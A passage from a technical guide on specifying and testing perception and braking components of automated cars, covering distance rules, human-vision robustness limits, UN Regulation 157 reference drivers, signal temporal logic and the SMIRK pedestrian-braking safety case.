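In slow traffic, the test can fail a car for driving lawfully. Suppose two cars are waiting in a queue, 2 metres apart. The one in front moves up 7 metres and stops again, leaving a gap of 9 metres. Under the requirement, the second car can't accelerate, so it has to stay where it is. A human driver would roll forward at walking pace, where a two-second gap is about 3 metres.

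The requirement is very lenient at high speed. A car at 100 km/h may accelerate when it is 11 metres, or 0.4 seconds, behind another. This doesn't contradict the researchers' claim, because they meant to catch only clear violations, but it is further evidence that a single distance is a poor substitute for a time gap.

None of the seven driving requirements mentions speed. The component predicts steering and acceleration from a single camera image, which doesn't show how fast the car or another vehicle is moving. The pass rate for the 10-metre requirement was below 90%, but the paper doesn't report the car's speed in any of the failures. The researchers who examined the failures checked whether the images were realistic and whether another vehicle was within 10 metres, so they would have counted a car creeping forward in a queue as a genuine failure.

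The developers could limit the requirement to speeds above 5 metres per second. The simulator records the car's speed with each image, so a tester could then leave out images taken at or below that speed. Generated images have no recorded speed, so she couldn't tell which of them to leave out. If the component also took the car's speed as an input, she could pair each generated image with a speed of 10 metres per second and judge the component's answer.

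Even then, a failure would be strong evidence of unlawful driving but not proof, since the gaps the manual recommends are advice and a court would apply the words of the law.

The requirements for traffic lights have the same omission. A car already standing at a red light can't decelerate, and a car already at the speed limit shouldn't accelerate because the light is green. The suggested limit of 25 metres for red lights doesn't solve the problem, because a car at 60 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared.

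*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the 10-metre requirement, again without a speed, but the omission matters less here. The method starts with 100 images on which the component behaves correctly. An image-editing model then changes one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, ten times for each image. Green, blue and teal vehicles consistently led to failures, and so did trucks.

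The car's speed matters less here, because at any speed the right decision shouldn't depend on whether the vehicle in front is blue. The size of the change in the component's predicted acceleration does matter. A change from just below zero to just above it fails the test, although a passenger wouldn't notice.

In *SeFaR*, the glossary is a set of trees. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green, blue and an open category for other colours. The tester can start with a broad change and follow the branches that produce failures. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compared the failing images with the originals and proposed teal, a colour that was not in the original tree.

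### Generated, simulated and recorded inputs

Testers can also take inputs straight from a simulator or from recordings of real traffic. Inputs from either source may not match the intended situation.

| Source | How an input can miss the situation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The picture breaks the precondition, or nobody could recognise what it shows | Classifiers, then people |
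| Simulated | The scene has the right distances but looks or moves unlike the real thing | The simulator's log for the distances, and comparison with real images for the rest |
| Recorded | The situation never occurred, or the label is wrong | A search of the recordings, then people |

Automatic checks alone can let through many bad generated images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), people reviewed images that had already passed automatic screening, 25 for each setting of the generator. Depending on the setting, they accepted 44% to 80% of the handwritten digits, 52% to 68% of the small photographs of objects and animals, and 88% to 100% of the pictures of clothes. The researchers wanted images on the border between two classes, so a generator that aims for typical examples would probably do better.

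Their experiment also shows that making images more recognisable can make them less varied. Keeping the generator closer to an average image raised the share of digit images that people accepted from 44% to 80%, but a measure of how much the accepted images differed from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152. A tester who keeps only the most typical sevens may discard the odd ones that a network would misread.

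Editing an existing image can break the precondition too. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder and colleagues have experts decide which features are irrelevant to a requirement. If the requirement forbids passing a stopped school bus, for example, the editor mustn't turn the bus into an ordinary car. An edit can also make an object's distance ambiguous. Suppose the editor replaces a car 1.5 metres tall and 9 metres away with a truck 3.5 metres tall, but draws the truck at the same height in the image as the car. The truck's height now implies a distance of 21 metres, but its wheels still touch the road at 9 metres. If the component accelerates, the tester can't be sure that it was wrong.

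A simulator avoids this problem because the tester sets the distance herself. For the 10-metre requirement, she could place a truck exactly 9 metres ahead, run the car at 10 metres per second, and confirm both values from the log. But she can vary only what the simulator has settings for, so she can't test a man carrying a mattress if it has no model of one. She can check some of what the settings don't cover by staging a few scenes on a test track, photographing them, and comparing the component's results on the photographs with its results on the same scenes in the simulator. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, relied on simulation throughout, and the section on pass marks covers their scenario counts.

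Recordings capture real light, dirt and people, but they may not include the situation to be tested. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a way to search recordings for a sequence of events specified in formal logic (the next section explains how this works). The researchers searched Argoverse 2, a public collection of 15-second driving recordings. Some showed school buses, but none of the buses stopped and extended its stop sign, so the researchers had to find dashcam videos online.

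Those videos came without maps or data from other sensors, which makes it harder to confirm that they show the right situation. According to the Virginia DMV, a driver must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, but not when travelling in the opposite direction on a road divided by a median or barrier. Software could check a map for a median, but when there is only a video, somebody has to judge from the picture, and a parked truck may be hiding the median.

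Labels on real images can also be wrong. Mozumder and colleagues checked ten photographs that people had labelled as showing someone with glasses and wavy hair, but that their classifiers had rejected. One showed a person without glasses, and four showed people without wavy hair. The error rate in the whole dataset is presumably much lower, because they chose only photographs that the classifiers had rejected. Checking such photographs still finds mistakes with less work than checking every image again.

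A recording also can't change in response to the car's actions. If the component signals the car to brake for the school bus, the dashcam video still moves at the original driver's speed. The tester can use the video to check whether the component detected the stop sign, but she needs a simulator or a test track to check whether the car would have stopped in time.

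## Deciding what counts as correct behaviour

An image or a recording gives the tester an input, but she still needs an expected result. A label is enough for a clear photograph of a stop sign, but it doesn't settle how much snow may cover the sign before a miss is excusable, or whether a car could have avoided a van that swerved in front of it. To decide such cases, she can measure what people can do, compare the car with a simulated reference driver, or write the rule as a formula.

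### What people can still see

Sahu and Carlan didn't report whether a person could still see the stop signs in their altered images. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to decide the correct behaviour for such images. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the component's decisions either.

To apply this, a tester needs to measure how much an image has changed. The setting on the image-editing software is a poor guide, because brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see and brightening a pale one makes it harder. Hu and colleagues therefore use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how good an altered image looks compared with the original. A VIF of 1 means that the quality is as good as the original's, and a higher value means that the alteration improved it.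 They define visual change as:

- 0, if people can't see the change or if VIF is above 1
- 1 − VIF, in all other cases

An image with a VIF of 0.3 has a visual change of 0.7. A second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether people can see the change.

The researchers used a checklist of hazards for computer vision, such as an out-of-focus camera, to choose which image changes to study. They selected eight of the 50 available in two software libraries: frost, blur, brightness, contrast, added noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

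About 2,000 people then took part in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants decided whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw both the original and an altered version. Hu and colleagues grouped the pictures by how much they had been visually changed and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse.

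They did this for two kinds of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** within the limit for people's accuracy, the component must be right at least as often on altered images as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** within the limit for people's consistency, the component must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on images that have barely changed.

The second kind doesn't need labels, because the tester only compares the component's outputs with each other. In some of the results for ImageNet photographs, the limits for the two kinds are far apart.

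| Alteration | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With contrast, people began to change their answers at 0.28 but stayed as accurate as before up to 0.77, because some of the changed answers corrected mistakes. Suppose people are right about 90 of 100 pictures. If the alteration makes them get five of those 90 wrong but five of the other ten right, they still score 90, although ten answers have changed.

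A tester should check the limits before copying them into a requirement. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, while its table gives 0.87 for both. The limits also depend on how many people took part. With more participants, smaller drops in performance become statistically significant, so the limit tends to fall and the requirement becomes less demanding. A study with few participants could miss a real drop in performance and so set a very demanding limit.

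### Thirteen models that all failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They don't find this surprising, because nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

The failures were often small. ResNet50, a widely used network, recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy in the original photographs and 99.08% after the researchers added noise. The drop of 0.45 percentage points was within the margin of error of about 1 point. To pass, ResNet50 would have had to score at least 1 point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, but even a perfect score would have been only 0.47 points higher.

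This verdict therefore means that the researchers couldn't rule out a drop, but it doesn't show that noise makes ResNet50 dangerous. A tester could narrow the margin by using larger batches of images, or specify how large a drop is acceptable (the next section covers such numbers).

A useless component can also meet the requirements easily. One that always answers "no car" gives the same answers before and after the frost, and its accuracy doesn't fall either. In the paper's example, a model that is right about one in three images, both original and altered, satisfies the correctness requirement. A developer has to add a separate requirement for accuracy on the original images.

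### Is human sight the right standard?

Human vision is a convenient standard because roads, signs and brake lights were designed for it. A tester can also explain a failure to someone who knows nothing about neural networks by showing them the picture that the component got wrong.

Hu and colleagues gave people a fifth of a second to look, to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver approaching a parked car may have several seconds. People who looked for longer would probably recognise cars through thicker frost, which would raise the limit. If a component has to replace a driver, a standard based on the shorter look may be too low.

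A requirement based only on human sight can also be too low, because drivers don't rely on sight alone. They also slow down when they can't see through fog. The requirement may allow the component to miss a pedestrian in thick fog, but the car still shouldn't continue at 100 km/h. The car needs a second requirement, for example to keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance it can see.

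In other cases, human sight may be too strict a standard for the camera. A car with radar doesn't need its camera to recognise a van through heavy frost if the radar has already measured the van's distance and speed. The developers could then require less of the camera and explain in the safety case how the radar compensates.

The limits also don't transfer from one task to another. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry photographs, the frost limit for correctness was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The researchers got similar results within ImageNet when they recalculated the curves from random samples of 60% of the pictures, so a tester can reuse the limits for similar images and the same question.

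Pedestrian braking depends on where a person is, but the experiment by Hu and colleagues covered only whether a picture contained a car. They left object detection to future work. Their definitions allow for it, since a tester can replace accuracy with a measure of how well the component finds and locates objects. The tester would need new human data, because somebody may see that a frosty picture contains a person without being able to tell whether the person is on the kerb or in the road. Participants would have to point to the pedestrian after a brief look, and the researchers would have to decide how much error to allow.

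### A reference driver in regulation

To avoid the van, a system must react to it as well as detect it. UN Regulation 157 covers the reaction for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

The text published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, gives a definite expected result for some situations, such as requiring the system to stop behind a stationary vehicle. In situations that the specific rules don't cover, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. That phrase is as vague as "safe", so an annex supplies two simulated drivers as guidance. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated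 vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, regulators expect the automated system to avoid an accident in these situations.

The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, another vehicle moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle in front brakes. When a vehicle cuts in, the first simulated driver, called performance model 1, behaves as follows:

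1. It ignores the other vehicle until the vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. This is the gap divided by the speed at which the car is catching up.
5. It reaches its full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

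A tester can simulate this driver and get the same answer every time. But somebody had to choose each number that defines the driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation doesn't give the reasons for these choices. They found some of the background in a separate document from the Japanese carmakers' association.

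### One cut-in, several verdicts

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a van in the next lane is travelling at 20. When the van is 24 metres ahead, it starts moving into the car's lane at a steady sideways speed of 1 metre per second. Both vehicles are 2 metres wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide.

The van's centre is 0.375 metres off its line after 0.375 seconds. Model 1 then takes 1.15 seconds to judge the risk and react, so it starts braking at 1.525 seconds. By then, the gap has shrunk by 15.25 metres to 8.75 metres. Model 1 needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the van's speed, so it hits the van at about 3.3 metres per second (12 km/h), and the crash counts as unpreventable by this standard.

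The regulation also contains a specific rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid a slower vehicle that keeps a constant speed if the time to collision is more than

relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment the vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first part is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. The vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

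For the van, the formula gives 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds. If we ignore the width of the marking and assume the tyre is level with the van's side, the tyre crosses the line after 1.05 seconds, when the gap is 13.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.35 seconds. Because this is longer than 1.18 seconds, the system has to avoid the van, even though model 1 hits it.

With a slower cut-in, the two verdicts can be the other way round.

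| | Fast cut-in | Slow cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Van's sideways speed | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Gap when the van starts to move over | 24 m | 30 m |
| Time to collision when the tyre is 0.3 m over the marking | 1.35 s | 0.9 s |
| Does the specific rule require the car to avoid the van? | Yes | No |
| Gap when model 1 starts braking | 8.75 m | 11 m |
| Does model 1 avoid the van? | No | Yes |

The verdicts differ because model 1 waits the same 1.15 seconds however fast the van moves over. During a slow cut-in, it can finish reacting before the tyre crosses the line, but during a fast one, the van is already well into the lane by the time it reacts.

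In the fast case, the specific rule should apply, because the regulation uses the careful driver only for conditions that the specific rules don't cover. In the slow case, the specific rule doesn't apply and the crash seems preventable under model 1, so the system should avoid it, and a tester who checked only the formula would wrongly pass a car that crashed.

Performance model 2 would probably avoid the crash in the fast case. It predicts from the van's sideways movement whether the two paths will meet, and brakes more gently when the danger is small. It never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, but it could avoid the van by braking at that rate from 1.3 seconds onwards, only 0.2 seconds before model 1 starts. The crash would then count as preventable under model 2 but not under model 1, although both represent careful drivers in the annex.

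### Do the models drive like people?

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from a US study that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, removed the driver's braking, and let each model take over.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
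| Median timing compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In 14 of the 38 cases, there would have been no crash even if nobody had braked, so only the other 24 tested whether a model could prevent one. Model 1 crashed in three of these. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, as in the fast cut-in above.

Model 2, by contrast, braked too early. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five cases, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Passengers would dislike a car that slowed down whenever a lorry drifted slightly within its lane.

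The comparison is slightly unfair to model 1 because the sample included only cases in which the human driver avoided a crash. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. They also excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered out of the way. However, 66% of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or even worse drivers than to careful ones. If so, a careful driver should have done at least as well, which makes model 1 look worse. The study had only 24 informative cases, too few to give a precise crash rate.

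If the reference driver is too slow, a tester may excuse an automated car for a crash that most people would have avoided, while a reference driver that is too cautious can make the standard impossibly strict. In an example from the paper, a vehicle drifts slightly towards the car's lane and swerves into it two seconds later. Model 2 brakes when the vehicle drifts, so the crash counts as preventable, although even a careful person might have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the swerve.

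Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways, and checking reference drivers against real crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday traffic. They would also compare when the driver brakes, since model 2 has no crashes and would look perfect to a tester who counted only crashes.

### What the reference driver leaves open

Both models respond only by braking. A careful driver who sees a van behind a slow lorry may slow down early because she expects the van to pull out, or she may steer around it. A crash that she would have avoided by steering could therefore count as unpreventable under either model.

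The models also don't cover pedestrians. Up to 60 km/h, the lane-keeping system must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". A tester can't tell from this whether the system passes if it slows from 90 km/h to 80 km/h before hitting a pedestrian. She could use the competent and careful driver as the standard, but the annex's three situations all involve other vehicles, so somebody would have to build and justify a new model for pedestrians.

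An automated car might do better than either reference driver, since it doesn't need the three-quarters of a second a human takes to move a foot to the brake. UNECE acknowledges in the annex that a system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. If the car could easily have avoided a crash that model 1 didn't, the tester has a good reason to report it, even though the regulation may not require her to fail the car.

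These numbers come from the 2023 text of Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that regulators have since adopted a further supplement, so a tester should check the current version before using the numbers.

The standard can also be defined without a fixed driver model. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal, for the UN's rules on automated driving systems in general, to treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach would be presumed better. A company could then use a better model than the two in the annex. Two companies could also reach different verdicts on the same cut-in, so a test card would have to name the model and its settings as the source of truth.

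### Writing the rule as a formula

The cut-in formula specifies a single moment to check the car, but many requirements concern what happens over several seconds. One example is "after the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the car shall brake at 4 metres per second squared or more within half a second". This could mean that the car must reach that deceleration only once, or that it must reach it and keep braking at least that hard.

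Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such rules so that a computer can check them. It combines conditions on measured values, such as "braking is at least 4", with words about time, such as "always" (written □) and "eventually" (written ◇). Each can have a time interval. If the report comes at time 0 and the test ends 1.5 seconds later, the two readings are:

- **Reach it once:** ◇[0, 0.5] (braking ≥ 4)
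- **Reach it and hold it:** □[0.5, 1.5] (braking ≥ 4)

The tester can also calculate the rule's robustness, which is the margin by which the car kept or broke it. Robustness is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if the car broke it. For a condition such as "braking is at least 4", the margin at each moment is the braking minus 4. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin in the interval, because one success is enough. For "always", it is the smallest, because one failure breaks the rule.

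Suppose the car records its braking every quarter of a second.

| Time since the report (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking (m/s²) | 0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Margin | −4.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Under the first reading, the robustness is the largest margin up to 0.5 seconds, which is +0.5, so the car passes. Under the second, the robustness is the smallest margin from 0.5 seconds onwards, which is −0.5, so the car fails. The tester can see that the car failed at 1.25 seconds, when it briefly eased off the brake.

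Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule combines quantities with different units. Suppose the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more and stay more than 2 metres from the pedestrian. If the margins are 0.5 metres per second squared and 0.3 metres, the robustness is the smaller number, 0.3, which comes from the distance. If the tester records the distance in centimetres, its margin becomes 30, and the robustness is 0.5, which comes from the braking. The car passes either way, but the number no longer has an obvious meaning, and the choice of units can change which run appears closest to failure.

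### Searching for violations

A tester can see from a robustness value whether a run that passed was close to failing, which helps her decide what to try next. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, automated that decision in a simulator. Their simulated car had a neural network that recognised objects in camera images, simple models of radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and software to steer and brake.

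In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked car. The researchers varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the car's position in its lane, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. They searched in four steps:

1. They generated 195 tests that covered every pair of settings, and every combination of three for the settings they considered most important.
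2. They ran the tests and calculated the robustness of each rule.
3. They took the run that had passed by the smallest margin and altered its settings.
4. They kept altering the settings for up to 300 more runs, guided by robustness. Their method, simulated annealing, usually keeps a change that lowers the robustness, but sometimes keeps one that raises it so that the search doesn't get stuck.

They did this separately for three rules. The first forbids collisions. The second requires the camera system to detect a visible object within a set time. The third forbids a collision shortly after the system fails to detect or correctly locate a visible object.

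| Rule | Violations in the first 195 runs | Further violations in up to 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Detect visible objects in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a perception failure | 67 | 12 |

Any run that breaks the third rule contains a collision, so it also breaks the first. Each rule was broken in 67 of the first 195 runs, so the same 67 runs must have broken both. Every collision in the 195 runs therefore followed a perception failure. Tuncali and colleagues caution that such a sequence doesn't prove that the perception failure caused the collision, but developers can use it to decide where to look first.

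The third rule also led the search to 12 more collisions, while a search for collisions in general found only five. The more specific rule may have guided the search better. This is weak evidence, because the search relies partly on chance and the paper reports only one search for each rule. The paper also doesn't compare the searches with 300 randomly chosen runs, so a reader can't tell how much robustness helped.

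In a second scenario, the car turns left while another vehicle runs a red light. The search took 58 simulations and about two hours to find a collision that followed a perception failure. The system had misjudged the other vehicle's position, so it braked too late.

The researchers used simple driving software because they wanted to test the search method, so these figures don't measure how safe real cars are. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the car always obeys the rule. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide this for every system of this kind.

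### A precise formula for the wrong rule

A computer applies a formula exactly as written, including any mistakes. To introduce the concept of robustness, Tuncali and colleagues use a rule that the distance between two cars must always be greater than zero after time 5. In their example, the rear car hits the front one at about time 4. This collision violates the formula only because the simulated cars still overlap after time 5. If the rear car had dropped back before then, the simulation would have satisfied the formula despite the crash.

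The formal rule on detecting visible objects has a subtle gap. It requires the sensor to detect any visible, undetected object within a set time, unless the object disappears from view first. If the limit is 1 second and the camera takes 20 images per second, a detector that reports a pedestrian only in every 20th image never breaks the rule. The requirement's owner probably would not want to count that pedestrian as detected.

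Shortening the limit to a tenth of a second would close most of this gap, but the detector would then have to spot every new pedestrian that quickly. The owner needs one rule for how soon the detector must first report a pedestrian and another for how long it may lose track of them afterwards.

A formula can also be too strict. Suppose the rule is "The car shall never collide with anything." If a search for violations can control another vehicle, the easiest way to cause a collision may be to drive that vehicle straight into the car. Tuncali and colleagues suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects, or adding conditions for when the car should be able to avoid a collision. A reference driver could supply such conditions. A tester could put the simulated driver in the same situation and set aside the collisions it couldn't avoid either, though with model 1 she might set aside too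 many.

One rule for a comfortable ride combines two conditions. The car mustn't brake hard for too long when no collision is likely, and it mustn't brake hard and then release the brakes three times in quick succession. The second condition applies even when a collision is likely, so a driver who pumped the brakes to avoid hitting a child would break it. Unless somebody decides which takes priority, the rule is inconsistent with the requirement that forbids collisions.

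The tester can catch many of these mistakes before connecting the formula to a simulator. She writes a few short made-up runs, asks the owner which should pass, and checks the sign of the robustness for each. For the detection rule, she might include one run in which the detector finds the pedestrian in every image and another in which it does so in one image out of 20. If the owner wants the second run to fail and its robustness is positive, the formula is wrong.

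### Using more than one source

A single test may need all three. Suppose the tester simulates the fast cut-in and adds artificial frost to the camera images, with a visual change of 0.7. This is within both of Hu and colleagues' limits for frost, so she can reasonably expect the component to recognise the van about as reliably as it would through a clean lens. The limits come from still pictures of cars, though, so she would need new human data before using them to approve a product. The specific rule in Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid the van. She can then write "the gap is always greater than zero" as a formula and have the computer check it on every run.

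If the visual change is 0.95, people may no longer be able to recognise the van, so the camera's failure to detect it is easier to excuse. But the car shouldn't drive at 108 km/h when frost hides most of the camera's view. The expected result is then that the car detects the frost and either slows down or asks the driver to take over. Requirements that don't cover a frosted lens are incomplete.

The tester should record which source decides what counts as correct before she runs the test. If she waits until the car has hit the van, the developers can point out that model 1 would have hit it too, and a critic can reply that model 2 would probably have missed it. Some of these disputes never arise if the owner has chosen the reference driver in advance. A later section covers how to settle those that do.

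## Setting the pass mark: a pedestrian-braking example

A formula or a reference driver can determine whether a car passed one run, but the tester also needs to decide what percentage of runs must succeed and which results count toward that percentage. In one set of tests, the same pedestrian detector scored 78%, 96% or 99.8%, depending on which images a tester counts.

The detector belongs to SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that Swedish researchers and engineers built to show what a complete safety case for a learned component looks like. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets out its requirements, test scenarios and results, so a reader can follow a requirement from its wording to the verdict. The results don't show how well today's detectors work, because SMIRK uses a small network that the developers trained and tested on computer-generated people. The project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*,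 warns users never to put the system in a real vehicle. (RISE is the Swedish research institute responsible for it.)

The developers chose easy conditions. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian at a time, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### From "imminent" to 93%

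SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Missing a pedestrian violates the "if" part, and braking for anything else, which the developers call ghost braking, violates the "only if" part. The developers judged that either failure could kill someone. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract a car that suddenly brakes by itself.

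SMIRK works in four steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds if both keep moving as they are.
2. A neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector compresses that part of the image and rebuilds it. This works badly for things unlike the training data, so a large difference between the two pictures means that the object is unfamiliar, and SMIRK rejects it.
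4. If the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The first step defines "imminent" precisely, which NHTSA declined to do. The developers took the 4-second figure from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. With half a second's delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop, so it would stop more than 40 metres short of a stationary pedestrian. Many drivers wouldn't call a collision imminent with that much room left.

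The developers then wrote requirements with numbers for the part that recognises pedestrians:

| What they measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Identifying pedestrians within 80 m | "Accuracy of 93%" |
| False negative rate (misses) within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five consecutive images, within 80 m | No more than one miss in 99% of sequences |
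| Position of pedestrians within 80 m | Within 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second |

At top speed the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, so 80 metres is enough only if the pedestrian isn't coming towards the car. If someone runs at the car at 15 km/h, the gap closes at 85 km/h and the 4 seconds begin at 94 metres. SMIRK then has to assess a pedestrian at a distance for which it has no pass mark.

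The "only if" half also changed when it was applied to the learned component, becoming a requirement to reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". A man standing safely on the verge does resemble the training data, so this requirement doesn't stop SMIRK from braking for him. SMIRK relies on the radar to prevent that.

### Thirty-eight scenarios

To test the whole system, the developers listed six features of an encounter: where the pedestrian starts, how far away they are, what they look like, how fast they move, in which direction, and how fast the car is going. Combining the classes of these features gives 2,430 possible scenarios, which they cut to 25 using pairwise-coverage software. To test for ghost braking, they used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and cut 324 possible scenarios to 13. They also ran each of the 38 scenarios again with its numerical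 values randomly changed by up to 10%.

The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of classes, although *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* says they do. The six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of those. In the published list, just one pedestrian heads straight towards the car. The developers' features also include objects that stand still and objects that start on the road, but none of the 13 scenarios with objects has either, so no test shows whether SMIRK brakes for a cone standing in its lane.

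The speeds are also odd, because in about half of the pedestrian scenarios the car speed in the results lies outside the class the developers planned. Scenario 4, for example, calls for a medium speed of 10 to 15 metres per second, but the results give 18.9. If the results are right, no scenario with the child had a car going faster than 14 metres per second (50 km/h), although the system has to work at up to 70 km/h. A tester should therefore check coverage again after the runs, using the values the simulator recorded.

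The scenarios include no partly hidden pedestrians and no pedestrians who are off a collision course, because neither situation was among the features. SMIRK could therefore brake for everyone standing at the roadside and still pass all 38 scenarios.

### 93% of what?

The figures in the table come from the developers' tests of the detector alone, on their own still images from the simulator. "An accuracy of 93%" leaves the denominator unspecified, and the table shows three possibilities.

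| What the tester divides by | Hits | Result | Verdict at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images within 80 m | 101,320 of 105,588 | 96.0% | Pass |
| Images within 80 m that contain a pedestrian | 101,320 of 101,493 | 99.8% | Pass |
| Images of "occluded" pedestrians, at any distance | 609 of 778 | 78.3% | Fail |

The developers used the first reading, under which an image without a pedestrian can never produce a hit. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.1% on these images. If 8% of the images had contained no pedestrian, it would have scored 92% and failed.

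For the same reason, the first reading is stricter than it looks. A weaker detector that found 95,000 of the pedestrians would pass with 93.6% if the tester counted only images with pedestrians, but fail with 90.0% if she counted all images.

The first reading also works only with one pedestrian per image. Researchers later extended the data with scenes in which several pedestrians cross the road. If every image showed two pedestrians and a detector found both, dividing hits by images would give 200%.

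The third row fails, but that result also depends on how the developers define occlusion. They count a pedestrian as occluded when the box around them touches the edge of the image, so these people are entering or leaving the camera's view, with nothing in front of them. The 78% therefore doesn't show how SMIRK would handle a child behind a parked car.

The result is still important because these images account for 169 of the detector's 191 misses, although they make up only 0.6% of the images with pedestrians. They also tend to show people near the car. The camera has a 45-degree view, so 10 metres ahead, the edge of the picture is only about 4 metres to one side. Someone running in from there at 4 metres per second would be in front of the car a second later.

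The 78% breaks a requirement only if the 93% applies to each group of pedestrians rather than to all of them together. The developers do require SMIRK to perform "in all situations" within its operational design domain, for pedestrians up to 50 metres away. They report the low score as a known weakness but still conclude that the system meets its requirements.

### The road worker

Adding the anomaly detector improved the average false-positive rate but made the average worse on another measure. Without it, the network produced false positives in 0.42% of the test images within 80 metres, about four times the 0.1% limit, mainly because it misclassified cones and spheres as people. The developers had set the network's threshold to meet the limit using images in which the only objects were cylinders. With the anomaly detector, the rate fell to 0.012%.

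Engineers who hadn't helped develop the network then tested it on a third set of images, which contained three figures new to the network: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. In those images, the anomaly detector raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. That is 3.2% of the images, well below the limit of 7%.

Most of the extra misses involved one figure, the road worker. The anomaly detector wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them showed him. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* doesn't give the number of images that show him at that distance, but each figure appears in about a third of the 87,000 images with pedestrians, or about 29,000. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of them, which is over the 7% limit, although it meets the limit on average.

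The pedestrians used to train the anomaly detector were three adults in casual or business clothes. One requirement is that SMIRK identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and another is that it reject false alarms that look unfamiliar. The requirements don't contradict each other as written, but they can conflict in practice because the detector can't always distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object.

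### When a detected child counts as a false positive

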